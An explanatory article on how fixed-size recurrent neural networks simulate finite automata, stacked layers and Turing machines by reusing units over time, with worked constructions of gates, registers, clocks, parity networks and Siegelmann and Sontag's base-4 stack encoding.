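# How fixed-size recurrent networks carry out larger computations by reusing their units over time

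## What does it mean for a recurrent network to simulate a larger computation?

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple numerical units whose values feed back into the same units at the next step. Its size stays the same while it runs, but the total computation it has done grows with every step.

Ordinary computers can also use less hardware by taking more time. To multiply two 32-bit numbers, a processor can use an array of adders, roughly one for each binary digit of the multiplier, or it can use a single adder 32 times. With a single adder, the processor takes one digit of the multiplier in each cycle, adds a shifted copy of the other number to a running total if that digit is 1, and keeps the total for the next cycle. Unlike the array, this design needs a place to hold the running total and a counter to determine which digit comes next. A recurrent network that carries out a computation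 larger than itself must likewise use its own units to store intermediate results and keep track of which step comes next.

### The update rule

At step t the network computes

h[t] = ρ(A h[t−1] + B x[t] + b).

Here h[t] is the hidden state, the list of the values of all m units at step t, and x[t] is the input at step t. The matrix A contains the weights from unit to unit, and the matrix B contains the weights from the input to the units. The vector b adds a constant to each unit, and the activation function ρ then acts on each unit separately. A readout multiplies the hidden state by another matrix and adds a constant to produce the output. One application of the rule is called an update, or step.

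The number of units and all the weights stay fixed for the whole run, while the hidden state, the input and the number of steps vary. Only h[t] passes from one step to the next, so its m numbers must contain any information from earlier steps that the network will need later.

Three activation functions recur in the theory. The hard threshold gives 1 when its argument reaches a set level and 0 otherwise, so each unit holds one bit. The saturated-linear function σ(x) equals 0 below 0, x between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1, so a unit can hold any value from 0 to 1. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), ρ(x) = max(0, x), replaces negative values with 0 and has no upper limit. Since σ(x) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1), two ReLU units can replace one saturated-linear unit, and many results carry over from one to the other if extra units are allowed. Hard-threshold units cannot replace the other two kinds in this way,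 because they cannot hold fractional values.

### Unrolling a run into a deep network

Suppose that the input x arrives at the first step and every later input is zero, as in *A Quantifier-Reversal Approximation Paradigm for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hutter, Abadie and Bölcskei, 2025). The first update gives ρ(Bx + b), and each later one turns the current hidden state h into ρ(Ah + b). Writing out T updates in a row, which is called unrolling, gives a feedforward network, in which values only move forward from layer to layer. This network has T hidden layers of width m, and every layer after the first uses the same A and b. If inputs keep arriving, each layer also receives its own x[t].

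A network of 100 units that runs for 1,000 steps unrolls into 100,000 units with about ten million connections between layers, while the recurrent version stores the 10,000 weights of A once. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) describes the unrolled network as a circuit of size NT, for N units and T steps, with essentially the same weights at every depth. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a review of recurrence in vision, notes that a realistic recurrent network can unroll into a feedforward network too deep to be practical.

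Every run of a recurrent network is a deep network with shared weights, but most deep networks have different weights in each layer. Those layers can all be placed side by side inside one big recurrent network with no loops, and in that sense feedforward networks are a special case of recurrent ones, but this saves no units. To save units, the same matrix A has to compute one layer at one step and a different layer at the next, and the hidden state has to indicate which layer is due. Also, 10,000 weights cannot encode ten million independent ones at the same precision. A small recurrent network can therefore match a larger computation only if a short set of rules generates the larger one, as a short loop in a program generates many steps.

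Unrolling requires layers to share weights, but this restriction may limit a network less than it seems to. *Going in circles* reports an experiment by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, deep image-recognition networks in which connections skip over layers. When they forced the layers to share weights, performance on computer vision benchmarks stayed close to that of networks without shared weights.

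### Simulation and slowdown

Comparing a network with a different kind of machine requires a stricter definition of simulation than "does the same thing". *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata* (Siegelmann, 1996) gives one for machines that each have a set of states and a rule that produces the next state from the current state and the input. Machine N simulates machine M if there is a map that encodes M's states as states of N, and a map that decodes them back, such that encoding any state of M, running N on any sequence of inputs, and decoding the result gives the state M would have reached on the same inputs. The outputs must also match.

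In that definition, N takes one step for each step of M. Many constructions need more, and the number of steps N needs per step of M is called the slowdown. It can be constant or grow during the run. *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) describes a network whose slowdown is exponential. It uses a unary encoding, which represents a number n by something like n marks. A year later, Siegelmann and Sontag had a construction that takes about four network steps per machine step. Both are simulations, but only the second is of much use as a model of computing under limited time.

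Convincing constructions use simple encodings, such as one unit per state, because an arbitrarily complex encoding map could compute the answer itself and leave the network nothing to do. The choice of encoding also limits what follows from a simulation. In *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions*, Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei (2026) wanted a network that receives a real number x and outputs better and better approximations of f(x). The known simulations of general-purpose computers did not provide such a network because they encode their input in a form incompatible with feeding in x directly.

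### Finite automata and the first theorems

The simplest machine to simulate is the finite automaton. It has finitely many states, reads one symbol at a time, and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the symbol. It accepts a string if it ends in a state designated as accepting. For example, an automaton for the parity problem accepts a string of 0s and 1s if the number of 1s is odd. It needs two states, "even" and "odd", with "odd" as the accepting state. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. On the string 110, it starts at even, moves to odd, then back to even, and stays there, so it rejects the string.

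A network cannot copy this rule in the obvious way, with one unit that flips. Flipping is the exclusive-or function, and a single layer of units cannot compute that. The lecture notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) get round the obstacle by giving a unit to each pair of a state and a symbol. For parity that makes four units. Let E1 be 1 if the automaton was in the even state and has just read a 1, and define E0, O0 and O1 in the same way, with O for odd. The count so far is then even exactly when E0 + O1 = 1, and odd exactly when E1 + O0 = 1. With input lines x0 and x1 that signal the next symbol, the update is

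E0 ← ρ(E0 + O1 + x0 − 1)  
E1 ← ρ(E0 + O1 + x1 − 1)  
O0 ← ρ(E1 + O0 + x0 − 1)  
O1 ← ρ(E1 + O0 + x1 − 1).

Each unit becomes 1 only if the network is in the right state and reads the right symbol. The network starts with E0 = 1 and the other units at 0. When it reads 110, the active unit is E1 after the first symbol, O1 after the second and E0 after the third. The readout E1 + O0 is then 0, so the network rejects the string. Exclusive-or still takes two layers, but the network computes the second layer during the next step. The same four units can process a string of a million symbols, for which the unrolled version would need four million units.

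The same construction works for every finite automaton, a result the notes credit to Marvin Minsky's 1967 work. Siegelmann later showed that a network can simulate any finite automaton using any activation function that settles to two different values for very negative and very positive inputs. This takes 3sk units for an automaton with s states and k input symbols.

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled nerve cells as all-or-none units that fire if enough excitatory connections were active a moment before and no inhibitory one was. A network without loops can respond only to a bounded stretch of the past, but loops let activity circulate indefinitely, so a response can depend on something that happened arbitrarily long ago. They also said it was "easily shown", without giving a proof, that a network with an external tape can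 compute the same numbers as a Turing machine, and that without the tape it can compute only some of them.

The logician Stephen Kleene found their treatment of loops obscure and developed his own. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, proved that threshold networks can produce any behaviour that a finite digital automaton can. He also counted a machine's states by multiplying the numbers of states of its parts. By this count, m two-state units have 2^m joint states, so ten units have 1,024. Ten units cannot necessarily simulate every automaton with 1,024 states, however, and the construction in the lecture notes and Siegelmann's both use at least one unit per state. Kleene remarked in passing that one input cell could replace k input cells if it received their inputs in turn, with k moments on the new time scale for each moment on the old one. This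 is an early case of time-multiplexing, the use of the same units for different parts of a computation at different steps, but Kleene saw no advantage in it and did not pursue it.

In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott listed these nerve nets among the earliest definitions of a finite automaton. They also doubted that anyone needed a stronger machine, since few of the functions that require one come up in practice.

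### Stacks, Turing machines and precision

A finite automaton cannot do some easy tasks, such as deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s. The lead of one symbol over the other can grow past any number fixed in advance, so the automaton eventually runs out of states to record it.

A stack removes that limit. It is a list of symbols open only at the top, where a machine can push a new symbol on, pop the top one off, or read it. To solve the majority problem, the machine pushes each new symbol if the stack is empty or the top symbol matches it, and otherwise pops the top symbol. On 1011, it pushes the first 1, pops it when the 0 arrives, then pushes the last two 1s. The stack ends with 1s on it, so the input has more 1s than 0s.

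A Turing machine has a finite set of states, like an automaton, and a tape of cells that extends as far as needed. At each step the machine reads the cell under its head, and a finite table determines what it writes there, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. One example in the lecture notes is a machine that tests whether the number of 1s on the tape is a power of two. It sweeps along the tape, crossing out every second 1, and accepts if only one 1 remains but rejects if the number remaining is odd and greater than one. Given the input 11, the machine blanks the first 1 to mark the left end, crosses out the second, and reaches the end of the string. It then goes back, sweeps right again, finds no other 1 and accepts, having taken seven steps in total.

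Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for those to the right. Moving the head means popping a symbol from one stack and pushing one onto the other. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, given enough time and memory. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that recurrent networks with saturated-linear units and rational weights are Turing-complete by storing each stack in the digits of a unit's value.

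A simulation requires units, time steps, and enough bits of precision to store each unit's value and each weight. Precision matters because a network with m units of p bits each has at most 2^(mp) hidden states. If m and p are both fixed, the network is a finite automaton, however long it runs. A network with a fixed number of units can therefore be Turing-complete only if its precision is allowed to grow.

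### Existence, universality and learning

"A fixed recurrent network can compute anything" is a sentence that covers at least three claims, and the evidence for them differs.

One meaning is that for each task there is some network that does it. The approximation results of 2025 and 2026 have this form. Hutter and colleagues construct, for each polynomial, a network with fixed weights that reaches any desired accuracy if it runs long enough. Abadie and colleagues extend this to every continuous function on the interval from −1 to 1, using at most 5,320 units. That limit is the same for every function, but the weights depend on the function, so the theorem does not provide a single network that works for all of them.

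A stronger claim is that one network can perform all tasks with the same weights. Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network of 1,058 units can run any program without changing its weights because the program is encoded in the input. The network holds the description of the task in its hidden state rather than in its weights, which uses some of that state's numerical precision.

Neither claim implies that training will find the network. In these proofs, people calculate the weights one gate or matrix entry at a time. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on examples, and it may not reach a good setting even if one exists. So a network that fails to learn a task may still be able to perform it with different weights.

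## How can the same units do different jobs at different times?

Hand-built recurrent networks mostly combine three small parts. A gate passes a value on at some steps and blocks it at others. A register stores a value for later use, and a clock signals which step of a schedule the network has reached. Minsky's 1967 proof about finite automata also started with small parts. According to *Minsky's neural automata*, he first built gates, switches, impulse counters and simple arithmetic circuits from threshold neurons.

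### A gate without multiplication

The obvious way to switch a value q on and off is to multiply it by a control signal r that equals 1 or 0. A unit cannot do this with two of its inputs, because it only multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Jordan Pollack had designed a universal network in which unit values did multiply each other, and he conjectured that such products were necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that they are not. If r is 0 or 1 and q lies between 0 and 1, then

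rq = σ(q + r − 1).

For q = 0.7 and r = 1, the unit computes σ(0.7) = 0.7. For r = 0, it computes σ(−0.3) = 0. The formula fails for values of r between 0 and 1. At r = 0.5, it gives 0.2, while the true product qr is 0.35.

Small changes give other useful gates. The unit σ(q − r) passes q on only when r is 0. If q can be as large as M, the gate ρ(q + M(r − 1)) still closes completely when r is 0. A gate can depend on several conditions if another unit first computes σ(r1 + … + rk − k + 1), which is 1 only if all k control bits are 1. The lecture notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* point out that the ReLU gate ρ(q + r − 1) also stays closed when the control signal r is negative.

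### A register that holds or loads

A register needs two gates that open at opposite times. One admits a new value f, the other readmits the old value q, and a single control bit c chooses between them:

new q = σ[σ(f + c − 1) + σ(q − c)].

Suppose the register holds 0.4 and the new value is 0.9. If c = 0, the first gate gives σ(−0.1) = 0 and the second gives 0.4, so the register keeps 0.4. If c = 1, the first gate gives 0.9 and the second gives σ(−0.6) = 0, so the register changes to 0.9. Siegelmann and Sontag use the same pattern for a stack that either keeps its contents or pops the top symbol.

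The formula has two layers, so it takes two updates and three units: one for each gate and one for q. All units update at every step, so the stored value moves back and forth between q and the second gate, and the rest of the network has to read q at the right moments. A simpler design leaves q out. The outer σ changes nothing, since the sum inside it already lies between 0 and 1. Any unit that needs the stored value can therefore add the two gates together itself. With u and v for the gates, the register becomes

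u ← σ(f + c − 1)  
v ← σ(u + v − c),

and it loads or holds in one update with two units.

A value can stay in this register indefinitely because σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged. A curved activation function would change the value slightly on every pass. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, turns 0.4 into 0.38. This hardly matters for bits, since a later unit can push a value near 1 back towards 1. As Siegelmann showed, almost any activation function is enough to simulate finite automata, but storing arbitrary fractions requires a function with a straight segment.

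### A clock

The simplest clock is a ring of m units, each of which copies the unit before it. One unit starts at 1 and the others at 0, so the 1 travels around the ring. The position of the 1 is the phase, so a gate that should open in phase 3 takes its control signal from the third unit. A ring can also start itself from all zeros, as Siegelmann and Sontag's four-phase counter does.

A single ring uses one unit per phase, so a long schedule needs many units. Several rings of different lengths need fewer. Rings of 3, 5 and 7 units return to their joint starting position only after 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 steps, so these 15 units distinguish 105 phases. A gate for one of those phases reads one unit from each ring and opens only when all three are 1.

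A chain can replace the ring for a schedule that runs once and then stops. The last unit in the chain feeds back into itself, so the 1 stays there once it arrives. Other clocks signal at growing intervals, and the recent approximation proofs use one that signals at powers of two.

### Load, run and hold

With gates, a register and a clock, a network can take a number, apply an operation to it a set number of times, and keep the result. The tent map T is a good small example of such an operation. For a number s between 0 and 1, it returns 2s if s is at most 0.5 and 2 − 2s otherwise. Two saturated-linear units are enough to compute it, because T(s) = σ(2s) − σ(2s − 1).

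Let the clock be a ring of six units. Its first phase sets the signal L (load) to 1, the next three set R (run) to 1, and in the last two both signals are 0, which means hold. Four more units do the work:

in ← σ(x + L − 1)  
up ← σ(2s + 2R − 2)  
down ← σ(2s + R − 2)  
keep ← σ(s − L − R).

Here x is the input line, and s = in + up − down + keep. Each of the four units computes s as part of its own weighted sum, so no separate unit stores it. When R is 1, up and down compute the two halves of the tent map, and when R is 0, both are 0. The table follows the network from s = 0, with a new value of x at every step.

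| Update | Phase | x | in | up | down | keep | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | load | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | run | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | run | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | run | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | hold | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | hold | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | load | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The network loads 0.3, applies the tent map three times to reach 0.4, holds that value for two steps, and then starts on the next input. It ignores the input line between updates 1 and 7.

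Loading, running and holding each have their own units here, and most of these are at 0 at any moment. Only the units up and down are really reused, since they carry out all three applications of the tent map. Running for twenty phases instead of three would need a longer clock but no more units for the map itself.

### How an LSTM does it

Most recurrent networks in practical use have gates too, but of a different kind. The best known is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Each of its memory cells follows the rule

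new cell = F × old cell + I × candidate,

where the candidate is a newly computed value, F is the forget gate and I is the input gate. A third gate controls how much of the cell the rest of the network can read. With F near 1 and I near 0 the cell holds its value, and with the settings reversed it loads the candidate. The two gates can also both be near 1, in which case the cell adds the candidate to what it already contains and can work as a counter. The register above cannot do this, because a single control bit always closes one of its gates when it opens the other.

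The LSTM multiplies two changing values, which an ordinary unit cannot do. It computes each gate from the current input and the network's previous output, using learned weights. Each gate's value is strictly between 0 and 1, so stored values decay. With the forget gate at F = 0.99, only 37% of a stored value remains after 100 steps, whereas an additive gate with a control bit of exactly 0 or 1 loses nothing. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020) avoids this decay by analysing saturated networks, an idealisation in which the weights grow without limit and the gates settle at exactly 0 or 1.

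Leaky gates are much easier to train. Training works by measuring how a small change in each weight would affect the error. When an additive gate is firmly shut, small changes to its control signal or its input have no effect on its output, so these measurements give no indication that opening the gate would help. An LSTM gate is never completely shut, so small changes always have some effect on its output.

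### What a single update cannot compute

In the parity problem, the network's current answer h is 1 for odd and 0 for even. For each new bit x, the network must replace h with the exclusive-or of h and x, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. However many units it has, a network cannot do this in a single update if it represents "even" by one fixed hidden state and "odd" by another.

To see why, pick a unit whose value differs between those two hidden states, and suppose that it is higher for "even". The unit applies its activation function to the sum of a contribution from the old state, a contribution from the input bit and a constant. An even count followed by a 0 and an odd count followed by a 1 must both lead to "even", while an even count followed by a 1 and an odd count followed by a 0 must both lead to "odd". Each pair of cases includes each state once and each bit once, so the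 unit's two sums add up to the same total for both pairs. But the activation function never decreases, so the unit can have a higher value for "even" only if both sums in the first pair are larger than both sums in the second. The first pair would then have a larger total, which is a contradiction.

Goudreau and Giles (1993), in *On recurrent neural networks and representing finite-state recognizers*, list three ways around this limit: an additional layer of units, an additional time step, or connections that multiply. The time step is the simplest to try. Three units are enough:

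a ← σ(h + x)  
b ← σ(h + x − 1)  
h ← σ(a − b).

Unit a is 1 if at least one of h and x is 1, and b is 1 only if both are. So a − b is 1 if exactly one of h and x is 1, as required. A bit that arrives at one step affects a and b immediately and h one step later.

### Two strings on the same three units

When this network processes one string, it receives a bit every second step. Units a and b process the bit in one step and h computes the answer in the next, so each unit does useful work only half the time. The network can process a second string in the free steps.

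In the table, the first string, 111, arrives on odd steps, and the second, 010, arrives on even steps. All three units start at 0.

| Step | Input | a | b | h | Count that h gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (first string) | 1 | 0 | 0 | none yet |
| 2 | 0 (second string) | 0 | 0 | 1 | first string: 1 is odd |
| 3 | 1 (first string) | 1 | 1 | 0 | second string: 0 is even |
| 4 | 1 (second string) | 1 | 0 | 0 | first string: 11 is even |
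| 5 | 1 (first string) | 1 | 0 | 1 | second string: 01 is odd |
| 6 | 0 (second string) | 1 | 0 | 1 | first string: 111 is odd |
| 7 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 | second string: 010 is odd |

The two counts never mix, because h at any step depends only on h two steps earlier and on the bit that arrived in between. The network doesn't need a clock, but whoever reads h has to know whether the step is odd or even. In the same way, a loop that takes k updates can carry k separate computations, each at 1/k of full speed. Kleene mentioned this time-multiplexing in passing.

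### Splitting states to save an update

Like the outer unit of the register, h is dispensable. Since a − b is always 0 or 1, the other two units can compute it for themselves:

a ← σ(a − b + x)  
b ← σ(a − b + x − 1).

These two units process one bit per update, and a readout that subtracts b from a gives the answer. This does not contradict the impossibility argument, because an even count now has two hidden states. When the count is even, the units are at (0, 0) if the latest bit was 0 and at (1, 1) if it was 1. When the count is odd, they are always at (1, 0).

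Goudreau, Giles and colleagues (1994), in *First-Order Versus Second-Order Single-Layer Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this state-splitting and prove that it is essential. With an output layer added, a single layer of threshold units with additive connections can implement any finite automaton, but only if the network represents some of the automaton's states in more than one way. The four-unit parity network in the lecture notes splits both states according to the last symbol read. Splitting only "even" takes two units instead of four, and Goudreau and colleagues also found that splitting states selectively gives more efficient networks.

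Without splitting, the automaton needs connections that multiply, which make a network "second-order". With E and O for the two states and x0 and x1 for the two input lines, parity is then

E ← E·x0 + O·x1  
O ← E·x1 + O·x0.

Goudreau and colleagues proved that single-layer second-order networks are strictly more powerful than single-layer first-order ones. For an automaton with s states and k symbols, a second-order network needs s units, while a first-order network that splits every state by the last symbol needs sk. The second-order network still has to calculate sk products at every step, one for each unit in the first-order network. Splitting states avoids an extra update or layer but generally requires more units.

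Whether a network can solve parity by multiplication depends on the range of the factors. Linear recurrent networks, a family of modern sequence models, have no activation function between one state and the next. In the simplest version, each unit multiplies its value by a factor that depends on the input and then adds a term. One such unit can track parity if a 1 multiplies its value by −1 and a 0 leaves it unchanged. But in most of these models the factors lie between 0 and 1, so they can shrink a value but never flip its sign. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs* (2024) proves that at finite precision such networks cannot solve parity for strings of every length. In the paper's experiment, networks trained on strings of up to 40 bits did no better than guessing on strings of 40 to 256 bits, but they got every string right when the range of the factors was changed to −1 to 1.

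### A delay in place of extra layers

Engineers often stack recurrent layers. The first layer receives the input, each later layer receives the output of the one before it, and every layer also receives its own previous values. *Approximating Stacked and Bidirectional Recurrent Architectures with the Delayed Recurrent Neural Network* (Turek, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proves that a single recurrent layer can do exactly the same computation if its output is slightly delayed.

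Turek and colleagues put the units of all k layers of a stacked recurrent network into a single layer, with one group for each original layer. Each group receives its own previous values and those of the group before it. An input passes through the whole stack within one time step but moves through the single layer one group per step, so the answer comes out k − 1 steps later. The later groups start running before any input has reached them, so Turek and colleagues show how to choose starting values that put each group in the right state when its first input arrives.

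This reduces the number of layers but not the number of units. Five layers of 100 units become one layer of 500, and most of the weight matrix is zeros because at most 90,000 of its 250,000 entries correspond to connections in the original stack.

The delay adds very little time, because all the groups work simultaneously on different inputs. A sequence of 1,000 inputs takes 1,004 steps with a delay of four. Inserting extra updates, or micro-steps, between inputs also adds depth, but with four micro-steps after each input, the same sequence would take about 5,000 steps. However, micro-steps do reuse the same 100 units, with the same weights, each time.

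The delay works for a stack because each layer has its own loop and needs only one update to get from its old state to its new one. The three-unit parity network has two layers inside one loop, so h takes two updates to compute. The network cannot accept the next bit of the same string until h is ready, even if its output is delayed.

Turek and colleagues also trained LSTMs with delayed outputs. The delay had a second benefit in these experiments, because the network received some of the following inputs before producing each output. In one test, they hid 20% of the characters in Wikipedia text and trained networks with about 4.3 million weights each to fill them in. An ordinary one-layer LSTM scored 2.08 bits per hidden character (lower is better), and a five-layer one scored 2.16. One layer with a delay of eight characters scored 0.71, close to the 0.68 of the best bidirectional network,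 which processes the text in both directions. The delayed network also ran about four times faster than the bidirectional one. Most of the improvement must have come from access to the next eight characters, since additional layers did not help the ordinary LSTM.

In another of their tests, which is more relevant to depth, the networks had to output the sine of a weighted sum of 20 neighbouring inputs, some of which had not yet arrived. A one-layer bidirectional LSTM did worse as the function became more curved, because it can only add the results of its two passes at the end. The delayed LSTM stayed accurate as long as its delay covered the future inputs.

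### When reuse saves units

It may seem that with gates and a clock, a single unit could stand in for a whole layer by computing the layer's outputs one after another. Suppose that the layer has N units and that unit i computes σ(w_i·x + b_i), with its own list of weights w_i. The shared unit would need the weights w_1 in phase 1, w_2 in phase 2 and so on, but its incoming weights are fixed. The phase signal p_i therefore has to select among N separate units:

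g_i ← σ(w_i·x + b_i + M(p_i − 1))  
y ← σ(g_1 + … + g_N).

If M is large enough, only one of the g_i can be above 0 in any phase, and y gives the N outputs in turn. But each g_i is the original unit with a gate added, so a layer of 105 units still needs 105 gated units, plus the output unit y and a clock. The total is 211 units if the clock is a single ring, or 121 if it uses rings of 3, 5 and 7 units. The network also has to keep x unchanged for all 105 phases.

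If a layer's weights are arbitrary, no recurrent design can reproduce the layer with far fewer units. A layer of N units with N inputs has N² weights, while a recurrent network of k units with the same inputs and one output unit has about k² + kN. At equal precision, the network needs roughly as many weights as the layer, and solving k² + kN = N² gives k ≈ 0.62N. Running the network for longer does not reduce this number, because its weights and starting state already determine how it responds to any input.

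Horne and Hush, in *Bounds on the complexity of recurrent neural network implementations*, did a similar count for finite automata. To simulate any automaton with m states, the number of threshold units k has to grow at least as fast as √m. There are at least (2m)^m different automata with m states and binary inputs and outputs, so specifying one takes on the order of m log m bits. A network of k threshold units has about k² weights, and each contributes on the order of log m bits to the choice of network, so k² has to grow at least as fast as m. About log m units would have enough joint states to represent the m states, since k units have 2^k joint states, but they would have too few weights to specify every automaton. Four times as many states therefore require twice as many units, rather than just two more.

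Horne and Hush also proved that √m units are enough, up to a constant factor, if the network can pass values through several layers within each step of the automaton. Their lower bound assumes that the network encodes the automaton's state in as few units as possible, and they left open whether a looser encoding would need fewer units overall. Limiting all weights to 1 and −1 raises the number of units only to about √(m log m). But if each unit can have only two incoming connections, the number grows in proportion to m, and the advantage over using one unit per state disappears, because each unit has too few weights to encode much of the automaton's description.

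All these counts concern arbitrary layers and arbitrary automata. Many useful computations repeat themselves, and there the savings can be large. Adding two binary numbers is a simple case. At each position, the adder takes one bit from each number and the carry from the position before. If the total is 2 or 3, it carries a 1. With the lowest bits x and y arriving first, three units can do this:

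t1 ← σ(x + y + t2)  
t2 ← σ(x + y + t2 − 1)  
t3 ← σ(x + y + t2 − 2).

At each step, the units t1, t2 and t3 turn on when the total of the two current bits and the previous carry reaches 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The new carry is t2, and the next bit of the answer is t1 − t2 + t3. For 6 + 3, or 110 + 011 in binary, the totals from right to left are 1, 2, 2 and 1. The output bits in the same order are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which make 1001, or 9. The same three units can add numbers of any length, while the unrolled version uses three units per bit and needs 192 for 64-bit numbers. The network doesn't need extra registers to store the input because the bits arrive in sequence.

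Repetition can save many more units when each round works on the result of the last. Applying the tent map once gives a graph with two straight pieces, and each further application doubles that number. After 20 applications, the graph is a zigzag with 1,048,576 pieces. A network with a single hidden layer of saturated-linear units would need at least 524,288 of those units to reproduce this graph, because each adds at most two bends. The load–run–hold network can do it with 26 units, using four for the computation and 22 for a clock that makes the network load once, run 20 times and then hold. It needs precise arithmetic, because each application doubles any earlier rounding error.

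A small network can also simulate a large one whose weights don't repeat, if it stores those weights as data, as Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network does. The additive gate makes this possible because its control signal r can be a stored weight. If r is a weight of 0 or 1 and q is an input value, σ(q + r − 1) is their product, so one gate can calculate every product in a layer as the stored weights come up in turn. The small network can also encode the larger computation in the digits of its own fixed weights. The networks of Abadie and colleagues must do this because they have the same size limit for every function. Either way, using fewer units takes more digits and more time. A layer of 100 units with 100 inputs each and weights of 0 or 1 takes up to 10,000 bits to describe, and a network that reads one bit per update needs 10,000 updates to go through the layer once.

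## How does a fixed network simulate a Turing machine?

A Turing machine's tape can grow without limit, but a recurrent network has a fixed number of units. Siegelmann and Sontag solved this by storing the whole tape in the values of two units. The other units read these values and update them according to the machine's rule for the current situation. Siegelmann and Sontag presented the construction in 1992 and published a faster version in 1995.

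### A stack in a single number

If the tape symbols are 0 and 1, each of the two stacks that replace the tape becomes a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The top symbol is the first digit after the point. A stack that contains a1, a2, …, ak from the top down therefore has the value

q = (2a1 + 1)/4 + (2a2 + 1)/4² + … + (2ak + 1)/4^k,

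and the empty stack has the value 0. The stack 1, 0, 1 is 0.313 in base 4, or 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

With this encoding, every stack operation is a short formula. In the formula for popping, i is the top symbol.

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Push 0 | q/4 + 1/4 |
| Push 1 | q/4 + 3/4 |
| Pop | 4q − 2i − 1 |
| Read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) |
| Test for emptiness (0 if empty, 1 if not) | σ(4q) |

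Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, which makes room for a new first digit. Multiplying by 4 moves the digits back to the left, and subtracting 2i + 1 removes the old first digit.

Suppose the machine has to replace the top symbol of the stack 1, 0, 1 with a 0. Reading the top symbol gives σ(55/16 − 2) = σ(1.4375) = 1. Popping it gives 55/16 − 3 = 7/16, which encodes the stack 0, 1. Pushing a 0 then gives 7/64 + 16/64 = 23/64, which encodes the stack 0, 0, 1.

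### Why the values need gaps between them

The reading unit has to give exactly 0 when the top of the stack is 0 and exactly 1 when it is 1. A stack with a 0 on top has a value q of at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, while one with a 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4. Since no stack has a value between 1/2 and 3/4, σ(4q − 2) can rise from 0 to 1 in that gap.

Ordinary binary fractions have no such gap. A stack with a 0 on top of nine 1s would be 0.0111111111, or 511/1024, and a stack with a single 1 would be 0.1, or 512/1024. A saturated-linear unit that outputs 0 for one and 1 for the other needs a weight of at least 1,024, and every further 1 in the longer stack doubles this number, so no fixed weight is large enough for all stacks. Binary also gives the value 0 to both the empty stack and any stack of 0s. Base 3 with the digits 1 and 2 would distinguish these, but stacks with different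 top symbols could still have values arbitrarily close to each other, near 2/3.

In the base-4 encoding, the gaps repeat at every depth, as in the Cantor set. Each pop magnifies the remaining digits fourfold, so the next gap also falls between 1/2 and 3/4. One reading unit with fixed weights can therefore read the symbols in a stack of any length.

A hard-threshold unit could separate 511/1024 from 512/1024, because its output jumps from 0 to 1. In *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Siegelmann (1993) thought it unreasonable to assume that a physical device can distinguish arbitrarily close values, and therefore concentrated on continuous activation functions.

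Other encodings with gaps work too. *Turing Machines and RNNs*, by Yang, gives each stack one unit per tape symbol and uses base 3 with the digits 0 and 2. The unit for the top symbol then has a value of at least 2/3, and the others are below 1/3. Abadie and colleagues based their 2026 approximation networks largely on Siegelmann and Sontag's construction and also chose an encoding that lets a continuous piecewise-linear function read the first symbol.

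### One machine step in four updates

The machine's control states need units as well. Siegelmann and Sontag use one unit per state, except for the starting state, which corresponds to all of these units being 0. At every step, the machine considers its current state, the top symbol of each stack, and whether each stack is empty. It then enters a new state and does one of four things to each stack: keep it, push 0, push 1 or pop. With one control bit for each action, exactly one of which is 1, the new value of a stack is

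new q = K·q + P0·(q/4 + 1/4) + P1·(q/4 + 3/4) + D·(4q − 2i − 1).

Every product here multiplies a bit by a number between 0 and 1, so the additive gate σ(value + bit − 1) can compute it.

Each control bit comes from the machine's rule table, which the network must also evaluate without multiplying. Siegelmann and Sontag write the table as a sum of products of bits and use one unit for each product. Suppose that a control bit should be 1 if the state unit x is 1, the first stack has a 1 on top, and the second stack is empty. Let a be the first stack's top symbol and let e be 1 if the second stack is not empty. The control bit is then

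x·a·(1 − e) = xa − xae = σ(x + a − 1) − σ(x + a + e − 2).

The two top symbols and two emptiness tests make four bits, which in general would require 16 such units for each state. Nine are enough because each stack can only be empty, have 0 on top, or have 1 on top.

The calculation has four layers, and the network computes one layer per update. In the table below, the machine is in state A with 1, 0, 1 on its first stack and nothing on its second. Its rule is to pop the first stack, push a 0 onto the second and enter state B. This corresponds to replacing a 1 with a 0 on a tape and moving the head one cell. The letter s stands for the number of state units.

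| Update | What the layer computes | Units | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies of the state and the stacks, and the readings of both stacks | s + 7 | State A; first stack has 1 on top, second is empty |
| 2 | Products of state and reading bits | 9s + 13 | σ(x + a − 1) = 1 and σ(x + a + e − 2) = 0 |
| 3 | The new state and four possible values for each stack | s + 8 | State B; pop gives 7/16, push 0 gives 1/4, the other six values are 0 |
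| 4 | The sum of the four values for each stack | s + 2 | State B; stacks 7/16 and 1/4 |

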